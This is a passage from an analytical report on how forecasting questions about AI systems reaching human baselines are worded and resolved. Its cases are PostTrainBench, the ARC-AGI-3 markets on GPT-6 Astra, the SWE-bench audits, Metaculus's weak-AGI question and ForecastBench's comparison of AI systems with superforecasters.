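The draft defines the leaderboard precisely but leaves out much of what makes the milestone interesting. An agent could reach the threshold partly by guessing on GPQA, or by using a harness full of recipes for these particular tests. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures of technical questions, and either route could be an example. A rule against each would make the question longer and create new terms to argue about.

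A looser question could ask whether agents can do post-training as well as a skilled human team. That is closer to what companies and governments want to know, but forecasters then have to predict a judge's opinion as well as the agents' progress. The trader in the multi-agent market thought Yes had a 95% chance when the price was 82%, and blamed the difference on doubt about how the judge would read the rules. The figures fit that explanation if a judge would accept the event 86% of the time when it happens, since 0.95 × 0.86 is about 0.82. The trader also cut its stake by almost three quarters, partly because of this doubt, so vague rules can further reduce trading in a market that already has little.

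Precise rules are better than judgement for resolving when agents match the human baseline, because the milestone compares two published numbers. The broader question of whether agents can replace a post-training team is harder to resolve without judgement, because no leaderboard measures it.

A platform could ask both questions with the same deadline. Suppose forecasters gave a 70% chance of a crossing on the leaderboard by the end of 2027, but only a 25% chance that a panel of post-training researchers would judge agents equal to a human team by then. They would then be expecting that agents who crossed the baseline would probably still lack the broader ability. If the two forecasts later moved closer together, that would suggest forecasters had come to see the benchmark as a better measure of real post-training work.

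## How questions of this kind have been settled

Several questions about AI systems matching people have already had the problems that the draft tries to prevent. The closest parallel is a question about ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many levels a player finishes and how many actions the player takes compared with human testers.

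### Whether GPT-6 Astra reached the human baseline

Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves to Yes if the benchmark's creators judge that a model scores "at or above the human baseline". Traders at one point put the chance at 16%. The models released that spring were far below the baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%.

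Traders had already found that "human baseline" could mean several things. ARC Prize originally set the baseline for each level at the number of actions used by the second-best human tester, and capped the score for each level at 100%. One trader played an eight-level game in 469 actions, compared with a baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6%. The trader had used more actions than the baseline on a couple of levels, and the cap prevented better results on the other levels from making up for it.

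ARC Prize changed both rules on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline for a level became the median player's number of actions, and the maximum score for a level rose to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had affected the old baseline, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the lowest number of actions unreachable. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. One trader still sold Ṁ770 of No shares because the rules had changed, though they still thought No was likely.

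The new baseline is closer to typical play, but ARC Prize takes the median only among players who completed the level. In the 25 games with public results, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers finished each one. An average tester would therefore score well below 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar criticism of the previous benchmark, whose leaderboard listed human performance as 100% when typical test-takers scored about 53%.

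In September, ARC Prize published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model selects. Astra's best score there was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% with these features. The harness affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning was turned off.

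ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra and the human testers used. In a Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" on this measure.

These results support different rulings on the Manifold market.

| Reading of the rule | Result for Astra | Ruling |
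|---|---|---|
| A score of 100% in the Standard harness | 62.7% | No |
| A score of 100% in either harness | 99.9% | No |
| Fewer actions than the median player on most levels | 96% of levels | Yes |
| A statement by the creators that a model passed the baseline | ARC Prize made one | Yes |

The second reading is the most awkward because a tenth of a percentage point would decide the market. After the April change, a trader calculated that an AI system could score up to 115%, so strong levels could make up for a weak one. Astra's results suggest that they can make up for less than that figure implies. If nearly every level had earned more than 100% and nothing limited the total, the run that scored 98.6% should have scored well above 100%. ARC Prize probably caps each game's score at 100%, so an overall score of 100% would require full marks in every game.

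The rule's wording best supports the last reading, because it leaves the judgment to the benchmark's creators, who have said that Astra surpassed the human baseline. But ARC Prize was writing about action efficiency, and the rule is about what a model "scores", so a judge could reasonably insist on 100%. Web searches turned up no ruling by the market's author. The market runs until 31 December, and a model that scores 100% before then would settle part of the dispute.

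The 99.9% figure also spread without its qualification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasted that claim with the 62.7% figure and reported that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. A question that accepted a developer's launch post as final could have been resolved using a figure the developer later changed.

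### Questions with a lower threshold

Two other Manifold markets were about a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored above 50% in both harnesses, so most of the argument about the baseline doesn't affect them. After the April scoring change, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance of this happening before January 2027.

That market's author had promised to use ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, but the leaderboard's scoring changed after people had already traded. The author wrote that they would have preferred the original scoring, but reluctantly accepted the new rules because ARC Prize does not publish detailed results for the private games, so nobody outside could calculate scores under the old ones. The half-point change was too small to matter for a threshold of 50%, but a similar change could decide a question when the score is close to the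 threshold.

Users of the other market, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, argued at greater length about harnesses. In April the market's creator noticed that somebody had reached about 80% on the public games by putting Claude Opus 4.6 in a fairly simple harness. The creator feared that counting such results would turn the market into a race to submit a harness for verification. One trader replied that nobody could define "scaffolding" objectively, and wanted to resolve the market from the leaderboard. Another suggested banning third-party harnesses.

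None of these proposals clearly covers the Provider Adapter harness, which ARC Prize runs but relies on OpenAI's own features. The author doesn't need to decide whether that harness counts, because Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. If no other company had a verified score of 50% earlier, the answer is OpenAI under every interpretation that traders discussed.

Question authors have sometimes changed their definitions close to a deadline. Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had a deadline at the start of April 2026. On 24 February its author said that a model running in Claude Code would qualify, but that the score had to come from the model without agents. These rules conflicted, because Claude Code is a harness for agents. The next day the author decided to allow general-purpose harnesses but exclude those built for ARC-AGI. Traders who had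 assumed a stricter or looser rule had been predicting a different event.

Cost limits can also affect how a question resolves. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* restricts it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize reported twelve Astra results, covering six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The cheapest cost $17,332, so the limit, applied strictly, would exclude all twelve. ARC Prize has said it will list results from both harnesses, so it probably doesn't intend the limit to apply here, but a trader who held No shares could still cite it.

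A similar argument arose over OpenAI's o3 model and an earlier ARC benchmark. In the comments on Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, a trader argued that o3's score above 85% did not count because the run had cost more than the rules allowed. A cheaper o3 run had scored 83%. Another trader admitted to buying before reading the conditions.

Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* avoided most of this by counting only the entry that won the $75,000 prize for the top score. It resolved to No on 5 December 2025. When traders brought up commercial models such as GPT-5, one of them asked what those had to do with the market. The narrow rule made the market easy to resolve, but the result didn't show whether the best AI systems could reach 50%.

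### When the benchmark turns out to be faulty

A benchmark's defects may become known only after a question about it has been resolved. AI Digest's survey asked what the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be at the end of 2025, and OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark less than two months after that date. The audit was no reason to change the outcome, because AI Digest had asked for a published score.

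Open questions are harder to settle. Suppose a trader paid 60 cents for a Yes share in a market on whether a model would score 90% by the end of 2026. If the market's author cancels it after the audit, the trader gets the 60 cents back. If the market continues and the faulty tests keep scores below 90%, the trader loses the 60 cents. If the author switches to another benchmark, the share becomes a bet on a different event. All three decisions are defensible, so an author who waits until after the audit to choose one is also choosing who loses money.

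Switching benchmarks may not help for long either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026, then audited it too in July. The two benchmarks have different problems, so 90% on one doesn't represent the same ability as 90% on the other. The PostTrainBench draft limits this risk by comparing agents with the official models on the same version. A faulty test question then lowers both scores, although not necessarily by the same amount.

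### A milestone that nobody has tested

Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. The median forecast moved from April 2027 to August 2028 while AI models were improving quickly. The question's rules could explain this shift without any growing doubt about AI progress.

A single system has to pass four tests. It must score at least 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret, and reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. It must also pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

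AI systems achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2026, so the mathematics can't be the obstacle. But the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and an outsider could hardly confirm that a system meets this limit, because developers train their models on huge collections of web text and rarely publish the contents. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a comparable contest. AI companies also have little commercial reason to test a new model on a video game from 1984.

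A date forecast can move later simply because nobody runs the tests. If a forecaster sees a 3% chance each month that someone will demonstrate a qualifying system, the median date is about 23 months away. If a month passes without a demonstration and the estimate stays at 3% a month, the median is still about 23 months away, so the forecast date moves a month later. Sixteen such months would produce the entire shift from April 2027 to August 2028 without any change of opinion about AI.

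Better models should have moved the median date earlier, because they are more likely to succeed whenever somebody runs the tests. The tests therefore explain the later median well only if forecasters also came to think a proper demonstration was less likely, or expected a stricter reading of the rules. Some forecasters may also have become more doubtful that a system could pass the video game test or the Turing test. The median alone can't distinguish between these reasons, but a second question asking a panel whether an existing system could pass all four tests would help.

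PostTrainBench has less of this problem because its team regularly tests new agents. If the team stopped, forecasts of the crossing date could move later in the same way. This is one reason the draft cancels the question after twelve months without a new agent.

### Whether AI has matched the best forecasters

People can also dispute whether AI has matched a human baseline when everyone accepts the scores. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and the rest ask about data such as share prices and economic statistics.

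In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. In the test behind this finding, Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

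A high p-value means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they may not rule out a large difference either. With few enough questions, even a poor forecaster would be "indistinguishable" from a superforecaster.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) includes figures that show how much uncertainty remains on the questions from prediction platforms. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. To adjust for question difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier score.

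| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Cassi's system did better than the superforecasters by 0.0047. The intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.0089 and 0.0086, and the two answered different questions, so the standard error of the difference is about √(0.0089² + 0.0086²), or 0.0124. The 95% interval for Cassi's advantage runs from about −0.020 to +0.029. That range includes both a large advantage for Cassi's system and a deficit bigger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

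A claim that Cassi's system is better would need an interval entirely above zero. A high p-value is not enough to show that the two are equal. That requires choosing in advance how small a difference counts as equal, perhaps 0.005, and showing that the whole interval lies within that limit. Narrowing the interval that far would take about 24 times as many questions on each side, even if the two were exactly equal.

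The institute wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with outperformance, and warned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters took part, and that 57 of their questions from prediction platforms have resolved. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to comparing steadily improving AI systems with a two-year-old human result. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a better comparison.

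Dominus raises a different objection. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an entry can do fairly well by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50 on that index, and copying the price would have scored 70.93.

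The figure of 442 is less damaging than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus calls it the number of entries that scored worse than the market price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due. The benchmark did not give participants this later price, which is more accurate because it reflects ten more days of news. Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were shown. On the public leaderboard, 75% of entries scored no higher than copying that price would have, compared with 88% for the later price.

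The objection also doesn't refute the claim of parity, because most entries can lose to the market while the best ones match superforecasters, who saw the prices too. Before the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters had clear leads over the market, and about two such leads would be expected from luck alone. Dominus still takes both seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The objection does weaken the idea that a high score on these questions shows independent judgment, since much of the score may come from the price.

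The resolution of a forecasting question on this milestone would have depended on its criteria. If the question required only that an AI system rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, it would have resolved on 29 June 2026, when, according to Dominus, a system first passed them on the leaderboard. If it required a statistically significant lead, no system had qualified by August. The superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the index also depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. A question with a fixed threshold of 80.3 would therefore have remained open when Cassi's system stood at 76.6, even though the system was a point above the superforecasters.

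### The draft applied to PostTrainBench

Under the draft question, agents have not yet matched the official models on PostTrainBench. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score on version 1.2, at 43.8%, which is 4.6 points below the fallback threshold of 48.4%. The fallback applies because the team has not published a score for the official models on that version. Locus, the outside system that the team reportedly verified, also fell below the threshold, scoring 44.7% with an earlier model.

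Looser wordings would give different answers from the same record.

| Wording | Deciding result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The draft question | Opus 5.5 at 43.8%, against 48.4% | Not yet |
| When will an AI agent beat an official instruct model on PostTrainBench? | GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 89%, against 67% | By March 2026 |
| When will an AI system exceed the human baseline on a version of PostTrainBench? | Locus at 51.6%, against 51.1% | August 2026 |
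| When will anyone publish a score for an agent that matches the official models? | Opus 5.5 at 49.3%, against 48.4% or 51.1% | Autumn 2026 or not yet |

The first looser wording leaves out the average, so the function-calling win with Gemma-3-4B that Rank and colleagues reported is enough to satisfy it. A market with this wording would have resolved Yes months before the team dropped the function-calling test from the benchmark.

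The second leaves out the computing limit, which Locus far exceeded on PostTrainBench+. A judge would have to decide whether Intology's variant counts as a version of PostTrainBench. Clark described the result as beating the human baseline, which would support a Yes, much as ARC Prize's statement about Astra does on Manifold. To resolve Yes, the judge would also have to ignore doubt about whether Locus beat the official versions of all four base models or only one.

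The third question accepts any published score and doesn't name the benchmark version. The 49.3% for Opus 5.5 therefore counts, even though nobody knows who measured it. That score comes from version 1.1, where the official models scored 51.1%, so a judge who compares scores within one version would answer "not yet", while one who uses the estimate for the newest version would answer Yes.

The draft's own weakness is that its threshold is an estimate, which the team can replace at any time. If new runs put the official models at 49.6%, as a large correction to HumanEval might, agents would have 5.8 points left to gain. A correction to 43% would instead put Opus 5.5 over the threshold on the day the team published it, even if no one had tested a better agent. Such a large fall is unlikely, but forecasters should give it some weight until the team has rerun the official models.
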